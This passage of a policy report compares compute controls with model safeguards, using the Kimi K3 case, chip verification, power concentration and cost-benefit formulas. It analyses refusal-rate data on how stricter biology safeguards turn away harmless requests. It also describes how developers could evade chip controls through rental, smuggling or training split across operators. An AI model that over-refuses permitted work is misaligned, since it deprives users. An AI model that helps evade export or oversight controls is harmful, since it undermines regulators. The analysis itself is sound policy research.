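The immediate effect is small because BIS had never enforced the control on weights. In the longer term, the government has given up a general licensing requirement that could have applied when an American company sent advanced closed weights to a data centre abroad. Chips shipped to that data centre might need a licence, but a copy of the model run on them would not need one under this provision. Officials can still impose requirements on individual companies, as the June order against Anthropic shows, but they have to notice the problem first.

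### Doubts about the legal basis

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS has issued the rule anyway, reversing its earlier advice.

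BIS also argues that some renting was illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now says this included chips in another country if a Chinese company used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable, and an article in National Law Review is sarcastic about companies learning of the prohibition three years later.

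These doubts affect how well the rule will work even before a court resolves them. A cautious operator might turn away Chinese customers immediately, while another might keep serving them because it expects the rule to change. Agencies also seem to disagree about the rule. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in BIS's description of it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

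### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI previewed its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and that Moonshot claimed it came close to Claude Fable 5 on coding and agent tasks. The company planned to publish the full weights on 27 July.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he said that Moonshot had used an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said that it had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He called this use only likely, and access to GB300s doesn't prove that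 Moonshot trained K3 on them.

*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not responded publicly by the following day. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

The distillation claim met the most scepticism. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers complained about a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Moonshot also had at most about 18 days to use Fable 5 before the preview, because the model was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot could have learned from older models instead, and Anthropic had previously accused it of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody outside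 Moonshot can say how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

Further evidence about Moonshot's chips appeared in November. Bloomberg obtained financing documents that describe Moonshot's agreement to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China (summarised in Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The rental was worth 432 million yuan, or about $65 million. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

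Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and did not approve the financing. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, say they do not deal with the companies involved. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer named Moonshot. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an American licence for the chips.

Even if the documents are accurate, these servers did not train the version of K3 that Moonshot previewed in July, because the agreement dates from August. They are also too few to train a frontier model from scratch. If each server has the usual eight chips and each chip averages 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the 256 chips would complete about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, which is less than half a percent of the run in the worked example.

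### Why both sides can cite Kimi K3

People who think the controls fail can point out that, if Kratsios is right, a company that couldn't legally buy Blackwell chips got some anyway, rented others abroad and used an American model to make up some of the remaining difference. It then prepared to release the resulting model's weights to everyone. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls can't prevent such a release once the weights exist.

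The same accusations suggest that compute still matters a great deal. Moonshot would have had little reason to risk sanctions over barred chips if lawful ones were as good and plentiful. The rental price in the November documents is further evidence. Bloomberg estimates that it was about 350% above the American rate, so similar servers would have cost around $14 million in the United States rather than $65 million. At that premium, a company can buy far less computing with the same budget. Some of the premium may come from Chinese import restrictions or from the middlemen's risk of being caught, but both still add to the cost of getting the chips.

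K3 may instead owe most of its ability to good engineering and legally obtained chips. The controls would then have failed to stop Moonshot even though no one evaded them. That would be stronger evidence against the controls than smuggling is, because better enforcement wouldn't help.

Each explanation requires a different response. More customs checks might stop smuggled servers, and the November rule targets renting in countries such as Thailand. Neither would prevent distillation, which Anthropic can make harder by identifying and restricting suspicious accounts. If Moonshot used all three routes, closing one might have helped less than expected, because the company could have relied more on the other two.

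### How many chips get through

Stan's November article cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Even 500,000 chips would be about 2.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, but that would be more than three times the 145,000 H100s needed for the worked example's training run.

The distribution of smuggled chips matters as much as their number. A developer with 150,000 of them in one place could compete at the frontier, but if the same chips were split evenly among 100 companies, none could train a frontier model alone. The Qingyang agreement, if genuine, looks more like the scattered case. A small distributor apparently took out a bank loan to buy 32 servers and rent them to a developer that needed far more. Controls can therefore delay frontier training even when many chips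 get through, as long as those chips remain scattered.

Rented chips are harder to count than smuggled ones. Import figures for Malaysia or Thailand include chips that American and local companies use, and they don't show who rents the rest. The licence applications due by February 2027 could give BIS its first systematic record of large Chinese customers, though only those of operators that comply.

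### The gap between Chinese and American models

If the controls work, Chinese developers should be further behind American ones than they would be without them. The gap can be measured. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, and the gap had narrowed since 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that this gap is surprisingly small. Zhipu AI, which develops GLM, spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's training compute and can catch up only through algorithmic progress. How long it takes to match a given frontier model then depends on how quickly that progress reduces the compute required.

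| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to match the leader with a tenth of its compute |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 59 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

Only the fastest published estimate gives a delay close to the one the institute measured. The Chinese developers might have used distillation, put more of their compute into a single training run, or had access to more chips than their spending implies. Hacking tasks could also be unusually easy to catch up on. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that a tenfold disadvantage in compute doesn't necessarily leave a developer years behind.

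The controls may have had an effect even though the gap narrowed, since Chinese developers might have closed it completely without them. Scarcity may also have pushed those developers to find more efficient methods, in which case the controls may have done less than their supporters hoped. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* says that the restrictions raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much, if at all, they delayed that development.

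Economists often estimate a policy's effect through difference-in-differences, which compares trends in affected and unaffected places. They can also use a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unaffected places that resembled the affected one before the policy. No published study appears to use either method to estimate how much the American controls have reduced Chinese AI capability. China is hard to match with other countries, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, less than two months after the first controls, changed AI investment everywhere. Claims that the controls have delayed China by a specific number of months therefore rest on judgement.

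### Checks built into the chips

The November rule relies mostly on customer records. Some advocates of chip controls would rather have the chips provide evidence themselves.

A location check is probably the closest of these ideas to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Qingyang is about 2,500 kilometres from Bangkok, so the round trip between a server in Bangkok and a chip in Qingyang would take at least about 25 milliseconds. If the owner claims that the chip is in Bangkok but its answers always take longer than that, the seller has a reason to investigate. An owner can add delay to make a chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

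Location verification fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to respond from another machine. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and the lack of a response doesn't prove smuggling. But if a customer's chips repeatedly fail to respond, the seller could have grounds to refuse the next shipment. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some way of verifying their location.

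Usage metering, which is more ambitious, would record how much calculation a chip had performed, and perhaps whether it had worked with many others on the same job. This could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but only if the owner couldn't alter the record and a regulator could read it without learning the customer's secrets. The total amount of calculation alone wouldn't show whether a chip had been used for training or inference.

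The chip locks that Sastry and colleagues consider are the least developed proposals. A lock needs to withstand an owner who has physical possession of the chip, plenty of time and possibly a state's help.

These mechanisms address different ways of getting compute:

| Route | Licence needed now? | What a location check would reveal | What a usage meter would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips into China | Yes | The chips are not where they should be | How much they calculate, if they still report |
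| Buying chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Yes | Nothing unusual | How much they calculate, but not who owns the subsidiary |
| Renting a large cluster abroad | Yes, above 12 million TPP | Nothing unusual | A large job, but not necessarily whose |
| Renting small amounts from many unconnected operators | Generally no | Nothing unusual | Many small jobs |

Location checks would have helped with the servers in Qingyang but not with the alleged use of GB300s in Thailand, since those chips may have been where their owner said they were. For rented chips, checking the customer is more important than checking the hardware. New hardware features would also take years to have much effect, because the millions of chips already in use would lack them unless the manufacturer could add them through software.

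### Training across distant sites

A developer might be able to train a frontier model across many sites at once, each too small to attract attention (last row of the table). Whether this works depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model the size of K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, each exchange is 5.6 terabytes if every weight is stored in 16 bits. Sending that much data over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about seven and a half minutes. If the computation in each step takes 20 seconds, the chips would spend about 96% of their time waiting.

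Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train separately for a while before merging the results. If the sites in this example merged once every 500 steps, they would spend about 4% of their time on communication. But the copies of the model drift apart between merges, which can make the training less effective, and this problem tends to get worse as the number of sites grows.

Memory also limits how small a site can be. During training, chips typically hold about 16 bytes per weight, because they store adjustments and other running totals as well as the weight itself. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would need about 45 terabytes, the entire memory of 560 H100s, not counting the memory used for the text being processed. A site just below the November rule's threshold, with about 760 H100s, could barely hold one copy. Finishing the worked example's run in 100 days would take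 about 190 such sites, and coordinating that many copies of one model would be very difficult.

Splitting the same run between about 21 sites is more realistic. Each site would have around 6,900 chips and draw just under 10 megawatts, and satellites may not reliably detect sites of that size. But each would also have about nine times the computing power that triggers a licence under the November rule. Distributed training is therefore a more serious problem for a treaty that relies on spotting large buildings than for the November rule.

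A Chinese developer could still avoid detection by splitting its computing among 21 operators that don't know about each other, each of which believes its customer is a local company. The provision on linked data centres wouldn't help much, because no operator would know that the developer had linked them. To enforce the rule, officials would have to trace who paid for the computing.

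## Whether control of compute shapes institutions

Control of compute might matter even if it had little effect on how any particular model behaves, because it might determine who holds power over AI. The relevant institutional outcomes are which organisations build frontier models, who can set rules for them, how much other countries and firms depend on them, and how companies and governments share power. The causal graph described earlier had an arrow from institutions to compute. The claim here is that compute also strongly affects institutions.

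### AI as infrastructure

People who make this claim often compare AI to infrastructure such as a power grid. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026), a technology becomes infrastructure when other organisations arrange their work around it, need access to it to take part, and can't easily replace it. Herrera borrows the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, which is the ability to set the conditions under which others act, rather than to win a particular dispute. A cloud company that divides scarce chips among its customers has this kind of power even if it never tells them what to build.

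Control of compute may also affect what people know about AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations with the most compute set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that the terms on which researchers get compute and access to models influence whose findings count as credible, and regulators rely on those findings. But evaluators need access to models as well as compute. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, more chips would not have helped the institute evaluate it before release.

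Access to compute varies widely between countries. Some researchers distinguish a "Compute North", which can develop AI, from a "Compute South", which can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert", which has no meaningful capacity (*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Only 32 countries have data centres suitable for advanced AI development, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*).

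These inequalities are real, but they don't show that compute causes the institutional outcomes. Herrera describes his propositions as conceptual and untested. An opinion article, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), argues that the shortage of compute will ease within about two decades, but that the problem of making institutions legitimate will not resolve itself. In that time, a temporary advantage in chips could still become a lasting political advantage.

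### Who owns the chips, and where they are

The American share of compute is very large, however one counts it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where chips have ended up since 2022, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned them at the end of 2025. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) records who operates 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States.

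| Measure | American share | Chinese share | Main gap in the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute | 72% | About 10% | Says nothing about who owns it |
| Ownership of AI compute | 71% for the five largest owners alone | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips and offshore rental |
| Operation of data centres outside the United States, by investment value | 48% | 5% | No known operator for 36% of the value |

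The five American owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share was 63% in early 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

China's share is harder to measure because some of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the median figure would raise China's share of ownership from about 5% to about 8%, still far below the American share.

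A government can claim legal authority over a data centre because the centre is on its territory or because one of its companies runs it. A data centre in Germany run by an American company could therefore be subject to both governments. If American companies run about half of the AI compute outside the United States and China, the American government has some legal claim over roughly 80% of the world's AI compute. This figure is rough because the data on operators end in 2024 and include ordinary data centres.

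Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends not only on a legal claim but also on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, likewise warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its production sites establish government control. Counts based on headquarters and on production sites can also differ. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions they recorded in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory.

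### Owning compute and using it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents data that don't fit the idea that ownership of compute decides who builds frontier models. If it did, the largest owners should lead and companies that own almost no chips should be far behind. The figures below are median estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute it used | Compute it or its parent company owned |
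|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | About 5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | About 2.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | Most of what it used |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Amazon and Microsoft own huge numbers of chips, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes their internal AI labs as much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Access to compute therefore matters more than ownership for building frontier models. Ownership may still bring influence, since a cloud provider can raise prices or favour its own lab, but a lab that rents from several providers is harder to pressure. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI from at least three companies.

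### Money as a common cause

Money may explain much of the link between compute and institutional power, as it may explain part of the link between compute and model quality. It buys chips, but it also pays for lobbyists and products sold below cost. Herrera's framework itself puts finance before infrastructure.

Comparing companies with different amounts of compute could overstate how much compute affects their institutional power. Suppose, for example, that a company's money M, compute C and power P are related by C = 0.5M and P = 0.3C + 0.2M. A company with one more unit of compute than its rival also has two more units of money, so its power is greater by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. But if a government took away one unit of compute without taking any money, the company's power would fall by only 0.3, less than half the difference between the companies.

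Compute still matters, because restricting chips would block the part of money's effect that comes from buying them. In this example, an extra unit of money adds 0.15 to a company's power through compute and 0.2 directly.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 suggests that a company with enough money can get compute quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. It then signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google, and agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second site. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. Owning the chips did not bring xAI enough customers to justify keeping them all for itself, although it also planned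 to expand the second site.

Comparison with China doesn't show which of the two causes matters more, because Chinese AI companies have both less compute and less AI revenue. Export controls limit their access to chips, and China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Compute could become more important in its own right if supply can't keep up with demand. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If their share began at 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would have over 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly keep outgrowing the world total, however much money they had. Control over chip factories and over which customers come first would then give more power than it does while compute is easy to buy.

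### When governments change who has compute

Governments also affect who has compute. National Law Review reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge over the brief American restrictions on its H20 chip in 2025. Epoch AI says the resulting pause in official exports is why Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. A comparison of Chinese companies' chips with their influence in 2025 would therefore reflect these government decisions as well as the effect of compute.

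The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that a data centre's returns depend more on how quickly it can get power than on energy prices or tax incentives. Projects that wait years for permits or a grid connection do much worse. A state can therefore push investment elsewhere by pausing approvals for new data centres, even if it owns no chips.

The European Union shows that a government can set rules without having much compute. American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. Yet the EU has the most demanding of the AI laws discussed earlier, and it applies to any company that offers a model there. The EU's power comes from the size of its market, but it is limited because a developer could withhold a model from Europe, where firms would have few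 domestic substitutes.

The balance of power between companies and governments doesn't follow ownership of compute either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies rapidly increased their share of AI supercomputer performance between 2019 and 2025, but the American government could still restrict them. In 2026 it withdrew one company's newest models and influenced which customers could use another's. In February of that year it also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, though a court blocked parts of that action a month later. Procurement, export law and the courts mattered far more in these disputes than the number of chips each side had.

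### Switching off a model or its chips

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can cut foreigners off from hosted models within hours. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned of the consequences if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Even a country with plenty of its own data centres would have lost access just as quickly, because it didn't have the models' weights. The developer can also cut off access, and could do so for commercial reasons.

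A country that depends on imported chips feels export controls slowly, because it keeps the chips it already has. Restricting access to a hosted model is therefore a more effective way to put pressure on another state within a week, but chip controls are probably better for keeping that state from building its own frontier models over the next decade.

Open-weight models remove most of a government's dependence on the model's developer, although the developer can decline to publish the next version. The government still depends on whoever operates the chips. National Law Review reports that Chinese models, most of them open, accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. A ministry that downloads one of these models still needs chips to run it. If it rents them from an American cloud company, the American government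 may be able to order the company to end the ministry's access, even if the data centre is in the ministry's own capital. To be independent, the ministry needs its own copy of the weights and chips that no foreign company operates.

Few countries control both the compute and the models they use. American models underlie more than a third of the national AI projects that start from an open model, and Singapore's main project switched to a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most national projects still depend on Nvidia's chips. GZERO Media cites an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. Macron has proposed sharing such costs with countries including India, Brazil and Canada, which would leave participants dependent on each other instead of on a superpower.

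### How each approach can concentrate power

Compute controls can favour the companies and countries that are already ahead. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States never enforced, would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could receive. But Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that approved American cloud companies could have deployed chips in those countries without counting towards the caps. Each company would have had to keep at least 75% of its advanced compute in the United States and a group of close allies, and could have put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. A local cloud company would have had to compete for chips within its country's cap, while Microsoft or Google could have built data centres in the same country without using it. The 75% requirement would also have kept most compute where it already was.

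By contrast, a worldwide cap on the size of training runs would restrain the leading developers most, because smaller ones would rarely reach it. Governments could also use compute controls to give more people access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* suggests that cloud companies able to enforce export controls could instead monitor a shared public pool of compute. However, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* warns that national AI programmes often end up serving one favoured supplier.

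The cost of complying with duties attached to models can entrench large companies. If the required testing, security and paperwork cost $30 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $30 billion but 5% for one earning $600 million. California and New York reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, though a company growing past that threshold still faces a sudden extra cost. Model duties can also hold leaders back, as when OpenAI's own safeguards delayed parts of Astra's development and gave competitors more time.

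Both approaches can also give officials too much discretion, whether they allocate chips or approve a model's customers one by one. Discretion over compute may be more dangerous because it can affect everything a company does with its chips. But a decision about one model is easier to make privately and quickly, as the unpublished letters of June 2026 showed.

If chip licences cause entrenchment, American cloud companies should gain customers in the countries that need licences, and local cloud companies there should pay more for chips than similar companies elsewhere. If model duties cause it instead, the damage should appear among developers just above the legal thresholds, including those with plenty of rented compute. They might release fewer models, keep their revenue just under $500 million or sell themselves to larger companies.

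Researchers would also have to allow for concentration that would have happened anyway. The five largest owners' share of compute rose by eight percentage points during 2024 and 2025, when the Diffusion Rule was not being enforced and the Californian and New York laws were not yet in force. American controls on China and, from August 2025, the EU's obligations applied during that period, but cheap capital and rising demand for AI could explain most of the increase.

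## The conditions under which each kind of intervention does better

Whether a government should act on compute or on models depends on the threat it wants to reduce. A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

Net benefit = r × h × T × D − K

Here r is the share of dangerous actors that a measure reaches, h is the fraction by which it reduces the harm they do, and T is the number of years its protection lasts. D is the harm that all the dangerous actors would do in a year if nobody intervened, and K is the loss to harmless uses. The formula leaves out administrative costs and any effect on the balance of power between companies and states.

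### Two worked comparisons

Every number in this table is invented. Each threat would cause 100 units of harm a year, and each measure stays in force for three years, although its protection may end sooner.

| Threat | Measure | r | h | T | Harm prevented | K | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative developers abroad | Chip controls | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2 | 56 | 20 | 36 |
| Uncooperative developers abroad | Safety duties on models | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
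| Misuse of a hosted model | Chip controls | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 20 | −17 |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Safeguards on the model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27 | 10 | 17 |

Chip controls reach most of the developers abroad but stop working after two years, as the developers find better methods and other suppliers. The safety duties reach only the tenth of these developers who want to sell in a market that imposes them. The two measures would do equally well if chip controls protected for only 13 months, or if the safety duties reached 27% of the developers. K stays at 20 in this calculation because a rule can keep blocking harmless buyers after the dangerous ones have found a way around it.

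Safeguards on the hosted model reach nearly everyone who tries to misuse it. They protect for only six months, because misusers can then switch to an open-weight model with similar abilities, but that is still longer than the ten weeks or so needed to make them worth having. Chip controls would have to reach 62% of the misusers to do as well, which is implausible when a misuser needs only an account.

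The −17 for chip controls partly reflects how costs are assigned in the table. If a government already restricts chips because of the developers abroad, it has accepted that cost, and the three units of harm prevented here are a small added benefit.

### The price of stricter safeguards

K is hard to estimate directly. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) breaks the problem into two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm of all misuses divided by the total value of all legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio is a measure's effect on misuses divided by its effect on legitimate uses. If their product is greater than 1, the harm the measure prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

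SecureBio's tests of biology safeguards, described earlier, give examples of the targetedness ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol refused harmful requests about 66 times as often as harmless ones, and GPT-6 Astra about 18 times as often. Astra's refusal rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than Sol's for harmful requests and 3.7 points higher for harmless ones, so the ratio for the added strictness is only 4.5.

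Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and that refusing a request prevents all the harm or good that answering it would do. Refusal rates like Sol's are then worthwhile if answering the average harmful request does at least 150 times as much harm as answering the average harmless one does good. The added strictness is worthwhile only if the harm is about 2,200 times the good. Help with a pandemic pathogen could easily do that much harm, but help with a minor poison might not.

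Anderljung and Hazell expect measures close to the harm to be better targeted, because whoever applies them knows more about the situation. Restrictions on capability are blunter, but they are easier to justify when later measures would fail, when the possible harm is very large or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell explain the American chip controls on China partly by the few chances the United States has to intervene once China has the chips.

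### How quickly better methods offset a cut in compute

For a compute control, T depends on how soon the restricted developer can make up for the missing chips. Suppose the control cuts its compute by a factor f, and better methods multiply what each unit of compute achieves by g every year. After t years, the remaining compute achieves gᵗ/f times as much as the developer's full compute did at the start. The cut has no remaining effect when gᵗ = f, which gives:

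t = ln f / ln g

A tenfold cut lasts 2.1 years if g is 3 and 1.3 years if g is 6. Published estimates of g include both values. A hundredfold cut lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one.

The formula assumes that the developer gets no additional computing power. If its compute also grows n-fold a year, the delay falls to ln f / ln(gn). Gundlach and colleagues use 1.4 as the yearly growth factor for computing power per dollar. With g at 3, a developer that could keep buying new chips on a constant budget would therefore offset a tenfold cut in 1.6 years rather than 2.1.

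The formula also does not account for the frontier moving forward. A developer that offsets the cut has only caught up to where the leaders were when the cut began. Gundlach and colleagues assume, from trends up to 2022, that the compute behind the largest models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a rival whose compute stayed at a tenth of the leader's present amount would have one 250th of the leader's compute two years later. The formula therefore suits a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability, but it understates how long a control can preserve a lead.

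Chip controls might also lower g. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments. They measure an AI agent's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If a control halved the growth rate of a developer's experimental compute, g would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and a tenfold cut would last 4.2 years.

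Their evidence covers only part of this argument. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they predicted, but this doesn't show that experiments are what limits progress in methods. Their model also rules out a future in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment of the controls. It catalogues past innovations and the compute used to develop them, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. It predicts that American export controls will have little effect on the rate of algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware to develop such innovations. A developer that mostly copies published methods could also keep its g high, even if Whitfill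 and colleagues are right about the companies that invent them. For such a developer, 2.1 years is probably a better guess than 4.2.

### Six conditions

The terms of the comparison formula depend on a few facts about the threat:

| Question | Acting on compute does better if | Acting on models does better if |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the danger begin? | At the frontier | Below it, in models that developers still control |
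| Do the weights exist? | Not yet | Yes, and only the developer has them |
| Does the developer cooperate? | No | Yes, or the law can compel it |
| How concentrated is the supply of suitable chips? | A few companies make them, and few people own them | Common hardware is enough |
| How specific is the harm? | It is broad or nobody has identified it | It is known and narrow |
| How long must protection last? | Years, and it can start slowly | Months, and it must start now |

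Which kind of intervention does better can change over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets the biggest spenders reach higher performance than before. Dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to appear first among the biggest spenders and then spread.

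The earlier worked example needed about 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days. After four years, the same result would take about 1,800 chips if g is 3, or about 110 if g is 6. A government can watch a site with 145,000 chips, but it would struggle to watch everyone who owns 110. Even while a danger is confined to the frontier, testing cooperative developers' models is useful because it shows what will spread later.

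It matters whether a model's weights already exist, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem if other states need proof that it is gone, as Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026). Training leaves copies and saved versions on many chips, and nobody knows how to verify that all of them have been deleted.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI and sorts them by how hard they are to reverse. Creating or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, as is algorithmic progress. The spread of untracked chips is difficult to reverse. A state's refusal to accept inspections is reversible, because its leaders may change their minds. The comparison formula gives no extra weight to irreversible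 mistakes, so using it will tend to favour acting later than a cautious government should.

The concentration of chip supply has to last long enough to be useful. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now and customer checks as nearly ready. Meters built into chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Over those five and a half to eight years, with g at 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600. A meter designed to enforce today's threshold might therefore arrive after that threshold had stopped being useful.

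### A rival state's frontier programme

Most of the conditions that favor compute-focused interventions hold when a state trains its own frontier models. The danger begins with frontier models, the next models' weights don't exist yet, and the state will not submit to a rival's safety tests. The harm is also broad, since the models could strengthen many parts of the state's military and intelligence work.

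Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any real country, but they show how much a shortage of chips could matter.

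In the same scenario, diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. The leader would therefore also have to protect its weights and methods, and limit distillation. Diffusion contributes less as the gap closes, so secrecy helps most while the follower is well behind, and chips matter more as the follower gets close.

Model-focused rules that bind only the leader can backfire in this case. Gan examines a monthly ceiling on the risk that the leader's development may create. If the follower keeps racing, the ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because it slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

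### Biological misuse through open weights

If an open-weight model can already help someone make a pathogen, neither kind of intervention can do much, because nobody can recall the weights and the user needs few chips to run the model. Screening DNA orders and preparing health services would do more.

Before release, model-focused measures do much better than compute controls. The harm is specific, so a developer can filter the training data, test for the dangerous ability and keep the weights private if the model has it. In the experiments described earlier, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that filtering made small models much harder to retrain for this purpose. Compute controls could delay the model, but they would also delay all its other uses.

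Some specialised tools need so little compute that no rule on chips could restrict their use. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who reversed the goal of a drug-discovery program so that it favoured toxic molecules. Running on an ordinary 2015 laptop, the program produced over 40,000 candidates within hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. This example comes from chemistry rather than biology, and turning a predicted molecule into a weapon would take much more work.

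Anderljung and Hazell would still offer such programs only through a hosted service that blocks highly toxic results, with exceptions for approved researchers. The program in this example relied on public data and software, so a skilled person could build another one, but restricting access would leave fewer people with one ready to use. They expect controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis companies to matter even more.

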